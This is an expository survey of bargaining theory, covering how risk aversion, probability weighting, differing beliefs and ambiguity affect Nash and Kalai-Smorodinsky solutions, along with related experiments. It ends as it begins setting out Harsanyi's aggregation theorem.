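In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose two parties divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. If each party's utility equals its share, they split the dollar evenly. If party 1's utility is instead the square root of its share, it gets 33 cents under the Nash solution and 38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If its utility is the fourth root, which makes it still more risk-averse, it gets 20 and 28 cents respectively.

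To see why this holds for the Nash solution, let y be the solution, with disagreement worth 0 to both parties, and let x be an agreement that is better for party 1 and worse for party 2. Because y has the larger product,

u₁(x)/u₁(y) ≤ u₂(y)/u₂(x).

Making party 1 more risk-averse means replacing u₁ with h(u₁), where h is increasing and concave, with h(0) = 0. Doubling the input of such a function at most doubles its output, so the ratio on the left falls or stays the same. Therefore x still cannot beat y, and party 1's terms cannot improve.

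Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find this result hard to interpret because the parties agree on a riskless division. Roth suggested that the risk is strategic, meaning that each party is unsure what the other will do and sees some chance that the talks will fail. Volij and Winter reply that Nash's model does not include these chances.

Risk attitudes stop mattering when the agreement is a gamble. Suppose both parties love risk and value a share x of a dollar at x². Half a dollar is worth 0.25 to each of them and a coin toss for the whole dollar is worth 0.5, so they toss the coin. They would do the same if one of them valued its share at x¹⁰.

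### Agreements that may turn out worse than disagreement

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found an exception to the classical result that risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining. Risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement may leave a party worse off than if the talks had failed.

For example, suppose two parties divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of $16, and a party that does not win gets $4. Party 1 has utility √m for m dollars, and party 2 is risk-neutral. If disagreement pays nothing and p is party 1's fraction of the tickets, the Nash solution maximises

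(2 + 2p) × (16 − 12p),

and party 1 gets only 17 tickets. The $4 already gives it half the utility of $16, so it has much to lose from a breakdown and little to gain from more tickets.

If disagreement pays each party $6, the solution maximises

(2 + 2p − √6) × (10 − 12p),

and party 1 gets 53 tickets. Any agreement now asks it to give up a sure $6 for a gamble that may pay only $4. A cautious party needs better odds before it will accept, and its reluctance improves its terms.

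Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, also consider risky disagreement points, such as a lawsuit. Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar, and if they fail to settle, a court will give it all to one of them, each with equal probability. Party 1, with utility √x, values the lawsuit at 25 cents, while a risk-neutral party 2 values it at 50. The Nash solution gives party 1 about 37 cents, which is 13 cents less than its expected award in court.

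### When value is linear in money

In *Bargaining solutions without the expected utility hypothesis*, Safra and Zilcha (1993) extended both solutions to a wide family of preferences that violate expected utility. Some of these preferences have a suitable utility scale only for agreements that are close together. In that case, the procedure starts at disagreement, moves to the Nash solution among nearby agreements, and repeats this step until no nearby agreement is an improvement. Safra and Zilcha found no general rule for the effect of risk aversion, and gave an example in which a party loses because its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

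Volij and Winter get a definite answer by considering only Yaari's dual theory, in which value is linear in money and risk aversion comes only from the weighting function w. A party is risk-averse if w is convex and risk-loving if w is concave. In their model, two parties divide a dollar and may agree on any lottery over divisions.

The feasible set is convex in this model, although the parties violate the independence axiom. The parties can use the same random number between 0 and 1 to decide any two lotteries over divisions. They can arrange each lottery so that party 1's payment rises with the number and party 2's falls, without changing either party's odds. For each number, they then average each party's payments from the two lotteries. When two payments rise and fall together, a dual-theory party's value for the average payment equals the average of its values for the two payments. The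 parties' values for the new lottery therefore lie on the straight line between their values for the old ones.

If both parties are risk-averse, they can do at least as well by agreeing on a lottery's average payments as by using the lottery, as in the earlier division of $100. The feasible set is therefore the same as without lotteries, namely every pair of values that adds up to at most 1. The Nash solution is an even split, and a party with w(p) = p¹⁰ gets the same 50 cents as a party with w(p) = p². The first party finds lotteries less attractive, but this does not affect the split because the parties do not use one.

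If both parties are risk-loving, they prefer to gamble for the whole dollar. Any other efficient lottery has an all-or-nothing version with the same average payments, which both of them like at least as much. The Nash solution therefore chooses party 1's chance p to maximise w₁(p) × w₂(1 − p). If both have w(p) = √p, each gets an even chance. If party 1 becomes more risk-loving, so that w₁(p) = p^(1/4), its chance falls to a third. This reverses the classical result, since the party that becomes less averse to risk loses.

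The proof uses the same inequality as before. A party that becomes more risk-loving under the dual theory applies a concave function to its probability weights, just as a party that becomes more cautious under expected utility applies one to its utilities. It therefore gains proportionally less from a larger chance of winning. The only extra step is to rule out lotteries with prizes between nothing and the whole dollar. The concave function raises their value by no more than it raises the value of an all-or-nothing lottery that was previously worth the same, so they cannot become the solution.

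Volij and Winter liken the Nash solution to a tax on the party that has come to enjoy the agreement more. Under expected utility, if party 1's utility changes from linear to square-root, half the dollar rises from 0.5 to 0.71 of the whole dollar's value to it, and the solution gives it less money. Under the dual theory, if party 1's probability weighting changes from the square root to the fourth root, the weight it gives an even chance rises from 0.71 to 0.84, and the solution gives it a smaller chance of getting the dollar.

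### Two sources of caution

In rank-dependent utility, risk aversion can come from the utility curve, the weighting function or both. Köbberling and Peters separate these sources in *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*. They find that under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in a large class of problems, a party gains if its opponent's utility becomes more concave but loses if its opponent's weighting function becomes more convex.

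In the division of a dollar, party 1's share drops from 50 to 38 cents when its utility becomes √x. Probability weighting can have the opposite effect, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the towns have only policies A and B and draws between them. If both maximise expected utility, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a fair draw. If town 1 has w(p) = p² instead, the solution requires p² = 1 − p, so town 1's chance of the hospital rises from 50 to 62 per cent and town 2's falls to 38 per cent. A town that underweights its chances needs a larger chance to reach the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

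The Nash solution does not follow this rule. In the draws between A and B, it also favours the cautious town, giving it a two-thirds chance. Now suppose a compromise favours town 2, with utilities of 0.3 for town 1 and 0.8 for town 2. The table lists each solution's value to town 2, which maximises expected utility throughout.

| Agreements available | Solution | Town 2's value if w₁(p) = p | Town 2's value if w₁(p) = p² |
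|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and draws | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A, B and draws | Nash | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The same, with the compromise | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| The same, with the compromise | Nash | 0.57 | 0.80 |

In the last row, when both towns maximise expected utility, the Nash solution is a draw that selects A with probability 2/7 (about 0.29) and the compromise otherwise. When town 1 squares its probabilities, it gives that chance of the hospital a weight of only 0.08. Town 2 still loses as much from that chance as before, so offering it is no longer a good way to compensate town 1, and the Nash solution becomes the compromise for certain. Town 2 therefore gains from town 1's caution here, although it lost in the draws between A and B.

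This matters to an arbitrator who has to ask the parties about their attitudes to risk, because a party can sometimes gain by lying. If town 1 maximised expected utility but pretended to have w(p) = p², it could gain in both cases under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Under the Nash solution, the same lie would help it when only A and B were available but hurt it when the compromise was available too.

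### Delay and breakdown in alternating offers

Modelling the negotiation itself can help explain why caution puts a party at a disadvantage. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, the parties take turns proposing a division, and the other party accepts or makes a counter-offer. Delay hurts both parties because they discount the future. In another version, the parties are patient, but the talks may collapse after any rejection and leave both with nothing.

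If the parties maximise expected utility, the two games are equivalent. Waiting a round multiplies the value of an agreement by δ, which is the discount factor in one game and the chance that the talks survive a rejection in the other. As δ approaches 1, the agreement approaches the Nash solution, in which a party with utility √x facing a risk-neutral one gets a third of the dollar.

Volij and Winter show that the games come apart under the dual theory. Suppose party 1 has w(p) = p² and party 2 has w(p) = p. Let a be party 1's share when it makes the proposal, and b its share when party 2 does. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other party indifferent between accepting and waiting a round. With discounting,

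b = δa and 1 − a = δ(1 − b),

so a = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.99, party 1 gets about half the dollar. Its dislike of risk is irrelevant, because neither waiting nor the final agreement involves a gamble.

With a risk of breakdown, party 1 gives a survival chance of δ a weight of δ², so the equations become

b = δ²a and 1 − a = δ(1 − b).

Now a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ³), which is about 0.34 when δ is 0.99 and approaches one third as δ approaches 1. Party 1 behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with utility √x. Its share approaches what it gets in the ordinal Nash solution, while the agreement in the game with discounting approaches the one that maximises the product of the parties' dual-theory values.

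The breakdown game is this simple only when the weighting functions are power functions. With the 1992 weighting curve, the same proportional fall in the probability of agreement matters much more when agreement is certain than when it is already unlikely, as in the common ratio problem. This violates Rubinstein's assumption that how much a party minds one more rejection does not depend on how many it already expects.

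Other bargaining rules can change the classical result even without probability weighting. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition under incomplete information, in which each party holds out hoping the other will give in. There a party can lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. In a model by Rasmusen, however, the more risk-averse party has less incentive to be tough and gets less.

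### What the experiments can tell apart

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe a negotiator's attitude to risk. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes experiments that tried to remove its influence. Two players divided lottery tickets that gave each a chance of winning a large prize instead of a small one, and both got their small prizes if they failed to agree. Under expected utility, a player's value is then their chance of winning the large prize, so Nash's theory predicts an equal division of the tickets even if one player's prize is much bigger. As the draws between A and B show, this design does not remove the effect of probability weighting if Nash's solution multiplies weighted chances.

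Roth and J. Keith Murnighan ran an experiment in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the $5 player did not know the other prize, agreements clustered around an even division of the tickets. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20 per cent of the tickets for the $20 player and 80 per cent for the $5 player, which equalises their expected winnings. Nash's theory does not predict this second cluster, because under scale invariance the size of the prizes has no effect.

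In *Risk aversion in bargaining* (1988), Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested the effect of risk aversion directly. They first measured players' risk aversion with choices such as $5 for certain or a gamble between $16 and $4. They then paired more cautious players with less cautious ones in two kinds of ticket game, one where disagreement paid more than the small prize and one where it paid less. According to Roth and Rothblum's theory, the more cautious player should do better in the game where disagreement pays more.

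The results supported this prediction, though Roth reports that risk aversion had a smaller effect than the players' knowledge of each other's prizes had in the earlier experiments. He acknowledges that larger prizes might strengthen the effect of risk aversion.

It is less clear whether these results also support expected utility. The next table gives party 1's predicted share of the tickets in the earlier game with prizes of $16 and $4 and a risk-neutral opponent.

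| Party 1's preferences and the solution | Disagreement pays $6 | Disagreement pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u = √m, Nash | 53% | 17% |
| Dual theory, w = p², product of values | 64% | 74% |
| Dual theory, w = p², ordinal Nash | 50% | 0% |

The experimental result is evidence against multiplying dual-theory values, which predicts that party 1 does better when disagreement pays nothing. It does not favour expected utility over the dual theory with the ordinal Nash solution, because both predict the observed direction. Volij and Winter similarly argue that the strict deadline in these experiments makes the game resemble the one with a risk of breakdown, since a player who rejects an offer near the end risks running out of time.

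*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports a later experiment in which one party bore the risk. Pairs of students had four minutes to agree on a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a sum that averaged €20. When the sum was certain, the agreed payment averaged €10.16, and 4 per cent of pairs failed to agree. When the sum was equally likely to be €12 or €28, the average payment fell to €8.80, and disagreements rose to 19 per cent.

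Across 195 agreements, each party's measured risk aversion reduced its share, as the classical result predicts. The estimates imply that a fixed-payment recipient with square-root utility got about €1 less than a risk-neutral one. If the other party had square-root utility, the recipient got about 50 cents more. These effects are small compared with Nash's solution for a certain €20, which would cost the more cautious party €3.33. Instead, almost all pairs split the certain sum evenly. The dual theory predicts this for two risk-averse parties, but a norm of equal division also explains it.

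The payments under risk fit the dual theory less well. If the solution multiplied dual-theory values, a recipient's own caution would not affect a fixed payment, but it did. Because of the four-minute limit, the results again do not rule out the version of the dual theory in which breakdown risk determines the shares.

The experiment also contradicts the economist Lucy White's prediction that bearing the risk would tend to benefit parties more risk-averse than their opponents. Instead, the less risk-averse residual claimants gained the equivalent of about 60 cents for certain, while the more risk-averse ones had no significant gain. Embrey and colleagues suggest that recipients could not see how risk-averse their opponents were and compensated them as if they were average, which would overpay those who minded risk less than average.

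None of these experiments tests Köbberling and Peters's distinction between utility and probability weighting. Embrey and colleagues, for example, fitted a single utility curve to each student's valuations of gambles, so any probability weighting was treated as curvature of utility. If weighting and utility have opposite effects, two large effects could partly cancel and leave a small average effect of risk aversion. A better test would measure weighting and utility separately before the parties negotiate.

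Beliefs can also be mistaken for risk attitudes. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* gives the example of a party that will receive either 100 or 200, with equal probability, if the talks fail. A risk-neutral party would settle for 150, and one with square-root utility for about 146. But if the risk-averse party thinks it has a 54 per cent chance of receiving 200, it will also hold out for 150.

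Dickinson therefore measured both in 63 pairs, who bargained over $2 in each of 15 rounds. In some rounds a random draw settled any dispute, and the players had seen 100 sample draws. Buyers and sellers each expected the draw to favour them, more so when the results were more spread out. Pairs with more optimistic beliefs were significantly more likely to end in a dispute. Risk aversion had no significant effect on disputes, but it weakened the sellers' final positions by about 10 cents.

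## What if the odds are unknown or the parties disagree about them?

So far, the parties have known the odds of every lottery and agreed on them. But many agreements depend on events with no given odds. For example, an employer and a union can make next year's wages depend on the state of the economy. *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (Driesen, Lombardi and Peters, 2016) studies such contracts in a model where the parties divide a dollar, and the division can depend on which of several states of the world occurs.

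The analysis begins with parties who follow Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility (1954). Each party assigns its own probabilities to the states and values a contract by its expected utility under those probabilities. The probabilities may differ between parties.

### Bets on different beliefs

Suppose two risk-neutral parties are dividing a dollar. Party 1 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the economy will grow, and party 2 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. An even split would give each of them 50 cents. If instead party 1 gets the whole dollar when the economy grows and party 2 gets it otherwise, each of them expects 70 cents, and their expectations add up to $1.40.

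Risk-averse parties also gain from betting, but they bet less. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, the best even-handed contract gives 84 cents to the party whose prediction comes true and 16 cents to the other. Each party finds this contract as good as 58 cents for certain.

Driesen and colleagues prove that such gains exist whenever the parties disagree. If no party likes risk and all have the same probabilities, contracts that depend on the state add nothing to the feasible set, but they enlarge it if the probabilities differ for even one state. This is because the parties can take an agreement that gives both of them something and add a one-cent bet at odds between their two estimates. Both expect to gain from the bet, and the stake is too small for risk aversion to matter.

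The gains from disagreement can be large. If both parties are 99 per cent sure of state 1, they will probably split the dollar evenly. If party 2 then becomes 99 per cent sure of state 2, they can agree that each takes the whole dollar in the state it expects, and each values this contract at 99 cents. Under party 2's old beliefs, its share would be worth one cent. Driesen and colleagues therefore describe party 1 as exploiting party 2's ignorance.

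They also prove that if the parties start with the same beliefs and one of them changes its beliefs, the others cannot lose under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The others can lose under the Nash solution, as in one example where the opponent's value falls from 0.75 to 0.625 even though the feasible set has grown.

### Is agreement on a bet spurious?

The two parties who bet on the economy cannot both be right. If the true chance of growth is p, party 1's side of the contract is worth p dollars and party 2's is worth 1 − p dollars, so the two sides together are always worth one dollar. The extra 40 cents exist only because the parties disagree.

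In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Philippe Mongin argued that a consensus of this kind has little authority because the parties support the same option for conflicting reasons. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made a similar argument in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). In their example, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. One of them must lose, so their agreement is a poor reason to approve of the duel.

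Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that a group follow its members' unanimous preference only when the members agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. They prove that if a group follows this rule, and the group and its members all maximise expected utility, then under some technical conditions the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

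An arbitrator who gave both parties equal weight would put the chance of growth at one half. The bet would then be worth 50 cents to each risk-neutral party, no better than an even split. The 84–16 contract would be worth only 43 cents to each risk-averse party, so the arbitrator would reject it. In bargaining theory, this is an objection to the efficiency axiom, which rules out an even split whenever both parties prefer a bet.

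However, parties who disagree about the odds can still have good reason to cooperate. Suppose one town puts the chance of a flood at 30 per cent and its neighbour puts it at 20 per cent, and both would want to share the cost of a barrier if the chance were 25 per cent. In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed respecting a unanimous preference as long as some single set of probabilities would make the change an improvement for everyone. The barrier passes this test because both towns would gain at 25 per cent, but the bet on the economy fails because under any shared probability one party's expected gain is the other's expected loss. An arbitrator can apply the test without deciding whose probabilities are right.

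A defender of the bet can also question the arbitrator's authority. If the parties are bargaining for themselves and will bear the results, an arbitrator who forbids the bet overrules both of them based on an averaged probability that neither believes. This argument is weaker when the negotiators act for other people. If two town councils bet against each other, the losing town's residents bear the loss, including those who never shared their council's confidence.

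If each party knows something the other does not, each one's willingness to bet gives the other a reason to doubt their own probability. A mediator could tell each party what the other believes and ask whether they still want the contract. If both do, their remaining disagreement is harder to dismiss as ignorance, though at most one of them has the right probability.

### Ellsberg's urns

Savage's theory assumes that every party has probabilities, even if only subjective ones. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a choice in which most people seem not to have them. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains 50 of each colour. You bet on a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if the colour matches.

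Most of the people Ellsberg informally surveyed did not mind which colour they bet on. But they preferred to draw from Urn II whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit these answers. Someone who prefers Urn II for red must think the chance of red in Urn I is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the chance of black in Urn I is also below one half, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

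Probability weighting cannot explain the answers either. For any increasing weighting function w, a bet on red has a lower weight in Urn I than in Urn II only if its probability is lower, so the same contradiction follows. Weighting fails because the party has no probability to weight. Economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*, and call a party ambiguity-averse if it prefers known odds, as Ellsberg's respondents did.

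Ellsberg thought that many otherwise reasonable people would stand by such answers after reflection. He reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more practice in following Savage's axioms.

### Maxmin and Choquet expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maxmin expected utility (1989) replaces the single probability with a set of them, D. The party values a contract by its lowest expected utility over that set:

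V = min over P in D of Σ P(s)·u(s),

where u(s) is the utility that the contract gives the party in state s.

Suppose a party thinks the chance of red in Urn I is between 0.3 and 0.7, values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and judges each contract by its worst case. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.3 in Urn I and 0.5 in Urn II. The worst probability depends on the contract. If a contract is worth 0.4 when the ball is red and 0.6 when it is black, the worst case is a 0.7 chance of red, and the contract is worth 0.46.

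Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues derive this theory in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* from two main conditions that replace the independence axiom. First, if a party prefers one contract to another, mixing both with the same sure outcome must not change that preference. Second, if a party finds two contracts equally good, a contract halfway between them in every state must be at least as good as either. For example, the contract halfway between a bet on red and a bet on black is worth 0.5 whichever ball comes out. The second condition describes a preference for smoother results across states, so a party that satisfies it can still dislike mixing lotteries with known odds.

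Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler published in the same year, uses a single measure of belief called a capacity, μ. It gives an impossible event 0 and a certain event 1, and it never gives an event less than it gives some part of that event. But the values for separate events need not add up. The party ranks the contract's possible utilities from worst, u₀, to best, uₙ, and calculates

V = u₀ + μ(E₁)·(u₁ − u₀) + … + μ(Eₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

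where Eⱼ is the event that the contract yields uⱼ or more. This is the formula for rank-dependent utility, with μ(Eⱼ) in place of the weighted probability.

Suppose a wage contract is worth 1 to the union in a boom, 0.5 in a steady economy and 0 in a recession. If the union assigns a capacity of 0.2 to a boom and 0.6 to "boom or steady", the contract is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the union.

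A capacity is convex if, for any two events E and F,

μ(E) + μ(F) ≤ μ(E or F) + μ(E and F).

Schmeidler showed that a convex capacity corresponds to uncertainty aversion. He also proved that the Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over all the probabilities that give each event at least its capacity. In Ellsberg's problem, capacities of 0.3 for red and 0.3 for black correspond to chances of red between 0.3 and 0.7, so the two theories give every contract the same value.

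### Ambiguity and the shape of the feasible set

Ambiguity can make the feasible set non-convex even when the parties can divide a dollar however they like. In an example by Driesen and colleagues, both parties are risk-neutral, and both give state 1 a capacity of 0.9 and state 2 a capacity of 0.5. These capacities add up to more than 1, so the parties like ambiguity. If party 1 gets the dollar in state 1 and party 2 gets it in state 2, the contract is worth (0.9, 0.5). The reverse contract is worth (0.5, 0.9). No contract achieves the midpoint (0.7, 0.7) or any other point on the line between these two. The two contracts tie for the largest Nash product, and the best contract that both parties value equally is worth only 0.64 to each.

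A coin toss between the two contracts does not fill this gap, because any lottery in the model takes place after the parties learn the state. A toss at that point gives each party an even chance of the dollar, which is worth 0.5. If the toss came before they learned the state, and they valued it at the average of the two contracts' values, it would be worth 0.7 to each.

Driesen and colleagues prove that the feasible set is convex if every party's capacity is convex. The parties can average the payments from two contracts state by state. A party with a convex capacity values each contract by its worst case, and the average contract's worst case is no worse than the average of the two contracts' worst cases.

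The feasible set can be convex even when the parties' capacities are not, as in this example. Suppose party 1 has capacities of 0.75 for state 1 and 0.6 for state 2, and party 2 has the reverse. If each party gets the dollar in the state it favours, the contract is worth (0.75, 0.75), which is better for both than the opposite contract, worth (0.6, 0.6).

The averaging argument fails for the two towns because they cannot average a hospital in one place with a hospital in the other. Suppose they agree to adopt policy A if the government decides to build a motorway and policy B if it decides not to. If each town gives both decisions a capacity of 0.4, this contract is worth only 0.4 to each. Both would rather have the clinics, which are worth 0.45, even if they would prefer a fair coin toss to the clinics. An arbitrator who wants the benefits of a lottery should therefore use a device whose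 odds the towns know and accept.

### Who gains when a party becomes more averse to ambiguity?

Choquet expected utility separates aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk. A party becomes more averse to ambiguity if its capacity falls for some events and rises for none. It becomes more averse to risk if its utility for money becomes more concave. Driesen and colleagues compare the effects of these two kinds of aversion when all capacities are convex.

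Their general results cover monotonic solutions, under which no party loses when the feasible set expands. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic in this model because each party's utility from the whole dollar is always 1, so expanding the set does not change any party's greatest possible gain.

Under a monotonic solution, a party that becomes more averse to ambiguity can hurt its opponents but cannot help them. Contracts that depend on the state are worth less to it, so the feasible set shrinks. Greater risk aversion has the opposite effect. Because the party's utility is fixed at 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole dollar, a more concave curve raises the utility of every share in between, and the feasible set expands. Köbberling and Peters found the same contrast between probability weighting and utility when the odds are known.

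In the bet on the economy, each party values the contract at 0.70 under the original beliefs. Suppose party 1 becomes more averse to ambiguity, so that its capacity for growth falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and its capacity for no growth from 0.3 to 0.1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives party 1 the whole dollar if the economy grows and 17 cents if it does not. Each party values this contract at 0.58, so party 2 is worse off. Party 1 prefers the new contract to the old one, which it now values at only 0.50. The Nash solution does not change the contract.

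With three states, the Nash solution can even reward the opponent. Suppose two risk-neutral parties have the following beliefs.

| State | Party 1's probability | Party 2's probability | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Party 2 gets the dollar |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Even split |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Party 1 gets the dollar |

Each party values this contract at 5/8. Party 1 then becomes more averse to ambiguity, and its capacity falls from 1/4 to 1/8 for state 2 and from 3/4 to 5/8 for "state 2 or 3". Since party 1 already has the dollar in state 3, getting it in state 2 as well would now add only 1/8 to its value, but would still reduce party 2's value by 1/4. The Nash solution therefore gives party 2 the whole dollar in state 2. Party 2's value rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and party 1 ends up with 1/2, although it would value the old contract at 9/16. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution,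 both would instead get 0.6, which is less than party 2's original 5/8.

Driesen and colleagues use this example, but their theorem requires convex capacities and the ones they print for party 1 are not convex. The numbers above satisfy the condition and give the same feasible sets.

Risk aversion can also have the reverse effect under the Nash solution. In another of their examples, party 1 thinks that two states are equally likely, while party 2 puts the chance of state 1 at one quarter. If both are risk-neutral, party 1 gets the dollar in state 1 and party 2 gets it in state 2, a deal worth 0.75 to party 2. If party 1 becomes more risk-averse, it also gets a sixth of the dollar in state 2, and the deal's value to party 2 falls to 0.625. Both parties maximise expected utility throughout. The classical result fails because their different beliefs lead them to agree on a gamble, and a more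 risk-averse party 1 cares more about getting something in the state where it would otherwise get nothing.

### Can a coin toss remove ambiguity?

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone with a coin can avoid the unknown odds of Urn I by betting on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever ball is drawn, the bet has an even chance of matching its colour. Urn II offers the same chance, so there seems to be no reason to prefer it. Ellsberg had already accepted in a footnote that a coin might affect his respondents' choices if they could choose both the colour and the urn, but they could not.

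Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Raiffa assumed the toss removes the ambiguity. The party that puts the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7 could consider each possible ball in turn. It would then see an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, so the toss would be worth 0.5. But it could equally well consider each side of the coin in turn. Heads leaves it with a bet on red and tails with a bet on black, each worth 0.3. The toss is then worth 0.3, and the party still prefers Urn II.

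In Saito's theory, a party can give some weight to both views. If δ is the weight on the view that the toss removes the ambiguity, its value in this example is

0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ).

Raiffa's argument requires δ = 1. Saito considers both views legitimate, though the second makes more sense when the ball is drawn after the toss. A party might also refuse to take the bet the coin selects, for example if it slightly prefers red and the coin lands tails. In a negotiation, an enforceable contract would solve that problem.

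The order of the coin toss and the government's decision can therefore matter to the two towns. Suppose they tie the hospital to the motorway decision but toss a coin to choose which decision favours which town. If they toss it after the government has decided, each town has an even chance of the hospital, worth 0.5. If they toss it before, a town with δ = 0 still faces a contract worth 0.4. When a policy has to start before the uncertainty resolves, only the early toss is possible. Dividing the stakes avoids this problem, because a risk-neutral party that puts half its money on red and half on black gets the same amount whichever ball comes out.

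Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, also consider when the unknown odds become fixed. Suppose an urn holds two balls, each red or blue, and a party tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on before one ball is drawn. If someone filled the urn before the toss, the party has an even chance of winning whatever the mix. If someone fills it after the toss, a pessimistic party will fear two blue balls when the coin selects red and two red balls when it selects blue, so the toss is worth nothing to it. By this reasoning, a coin could protect negotiators against ambiguity about the size of an oil field, which is already fixed, but not against a rival who can respond to the result.

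A party that dislikes ambiguity does not necessarily like coin tosses. Ghirardato and Pennesi (2018), in *A general theory of subjective mixtures*, separate the two attitudes by measuring the midpoint between two outcomes without using a coin toss, much as Webb does. In their framework, a party can want to even out its results across states yet be neutral about a toss with known odds, or the reverse, so an arbitrator cannot infer one attitude from the other.

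### Do people use randomisation as a hedge?

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether people treat a random draw as protection against ambiguity. Each of their 434 participants saw two bags, one holding a red chip and a blue chip and the other holding two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up money to avoid ambiguity.

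In the control group, participants picked a colour and then a bag, and 50 per cent chose the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, knowing that a random draw would decide which choice counted. Someone who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of €10.20 whichever chip comes out, so the random draw has the same effect as Raiffa's coin. The share who chose the known bag for both colours was lower than in the control group, at 28.7 per cent when the random draw came before the choices and 25.3 per cent when it came after the chips were drawn. Two further groups, who answered six questions instead of two, gave similar results.

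Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants considered each choice on its own, while the other half behaved as if they had combined the choices and used the draw as a hedge. The timing of the draw made no significant difference, which surprised them because they had expected an early draw to be a weaker hedge. They had sealed the result of the early draw in envelopes to make the timing obvious. They accept that some participants may have followed a rule of thumb rather than hedging.

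A follow-up with 215 people varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. Under Ke and Zhang's theory, a random draw should offer no protection if the experimenter fills the bag afterwards. The share choosing the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower with a random draw than without one. The evidence is weak because the pandemic cut the study short and the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It suggests that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse participants ignored the order of events, while the rest either considered each choice separately or did not see the draw as protection.

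Experiments that offer a coin openly give less support to hedging. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, reports one by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler. Of the 35 participants who disliked ambiguity, only 6 liked a toss before the uncertainty was resolved, while 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. Neither of the two views of the toss explains this dislike, since even a party with δ = 0 is neutral. Akita and Nakamura, in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, have since proposed a theory of ambiguity-averse people who dislike randomising in advance. Baillon and colleagues criticise Dominiak and Schnedler's design because it paid participants for every decision, at stakes of ten cents, so those who considered their decisions together already had a hedge without the coin.

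Dominiak and Schnedler asked people what they thought of a toss, whereas Baillon and colleagues observed what people chose when a draw was already part of the procedure. The second situation resembles one in which an arbitrator asks several questions and promises to act on one answer picked at random. Some parties who dislike ambiguity will then appear not to mind it. Asking only one question avoids this problem but reveals less about how strongly the parties dislike ambiguity.

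Explaining the problem does not seem to remove people's dislike of unknown odds. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang found that their participants did not fully understand their choices. When the experimenters clarified the situation, choices moved towards what ambiguity-aversion theories predict, the opposite of what one would expect from Raiffa's call for more practice.

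## Can a group reasonably prefer a draw to each of its possible results?

A person who prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either for certain violates the independence axiom. Under Nash's solution, the two towns violate it as a group even if each town maximises expected utility, because a fair draw for the hospital has a larger product of gains than building it in town 1 (policy A) or in town 2 (policy B). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a group must meet the same standards as a single decision-maker.

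### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must add up its members' utilities if three conditions hold:

- every member maximises expected utility;
- the group also maximises expected utility, on a scale of its own;
- if all the members find two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

By the third condition, the group's value for a lottery depends only on what the lottery is worth to the members. For two towns, it is some function F(u₁, u₂). Take two agreements, worth u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂) to the towns, and a draw that selects the first with probability p. The draw is worth pu + (1 − p)v to the towns because they maximise expected utility. The group does too, so its value for the draw is the average of its values for the two agreements:

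F(pu + (1 − p)v) = p·F(u) + (1 − p)·F(v).

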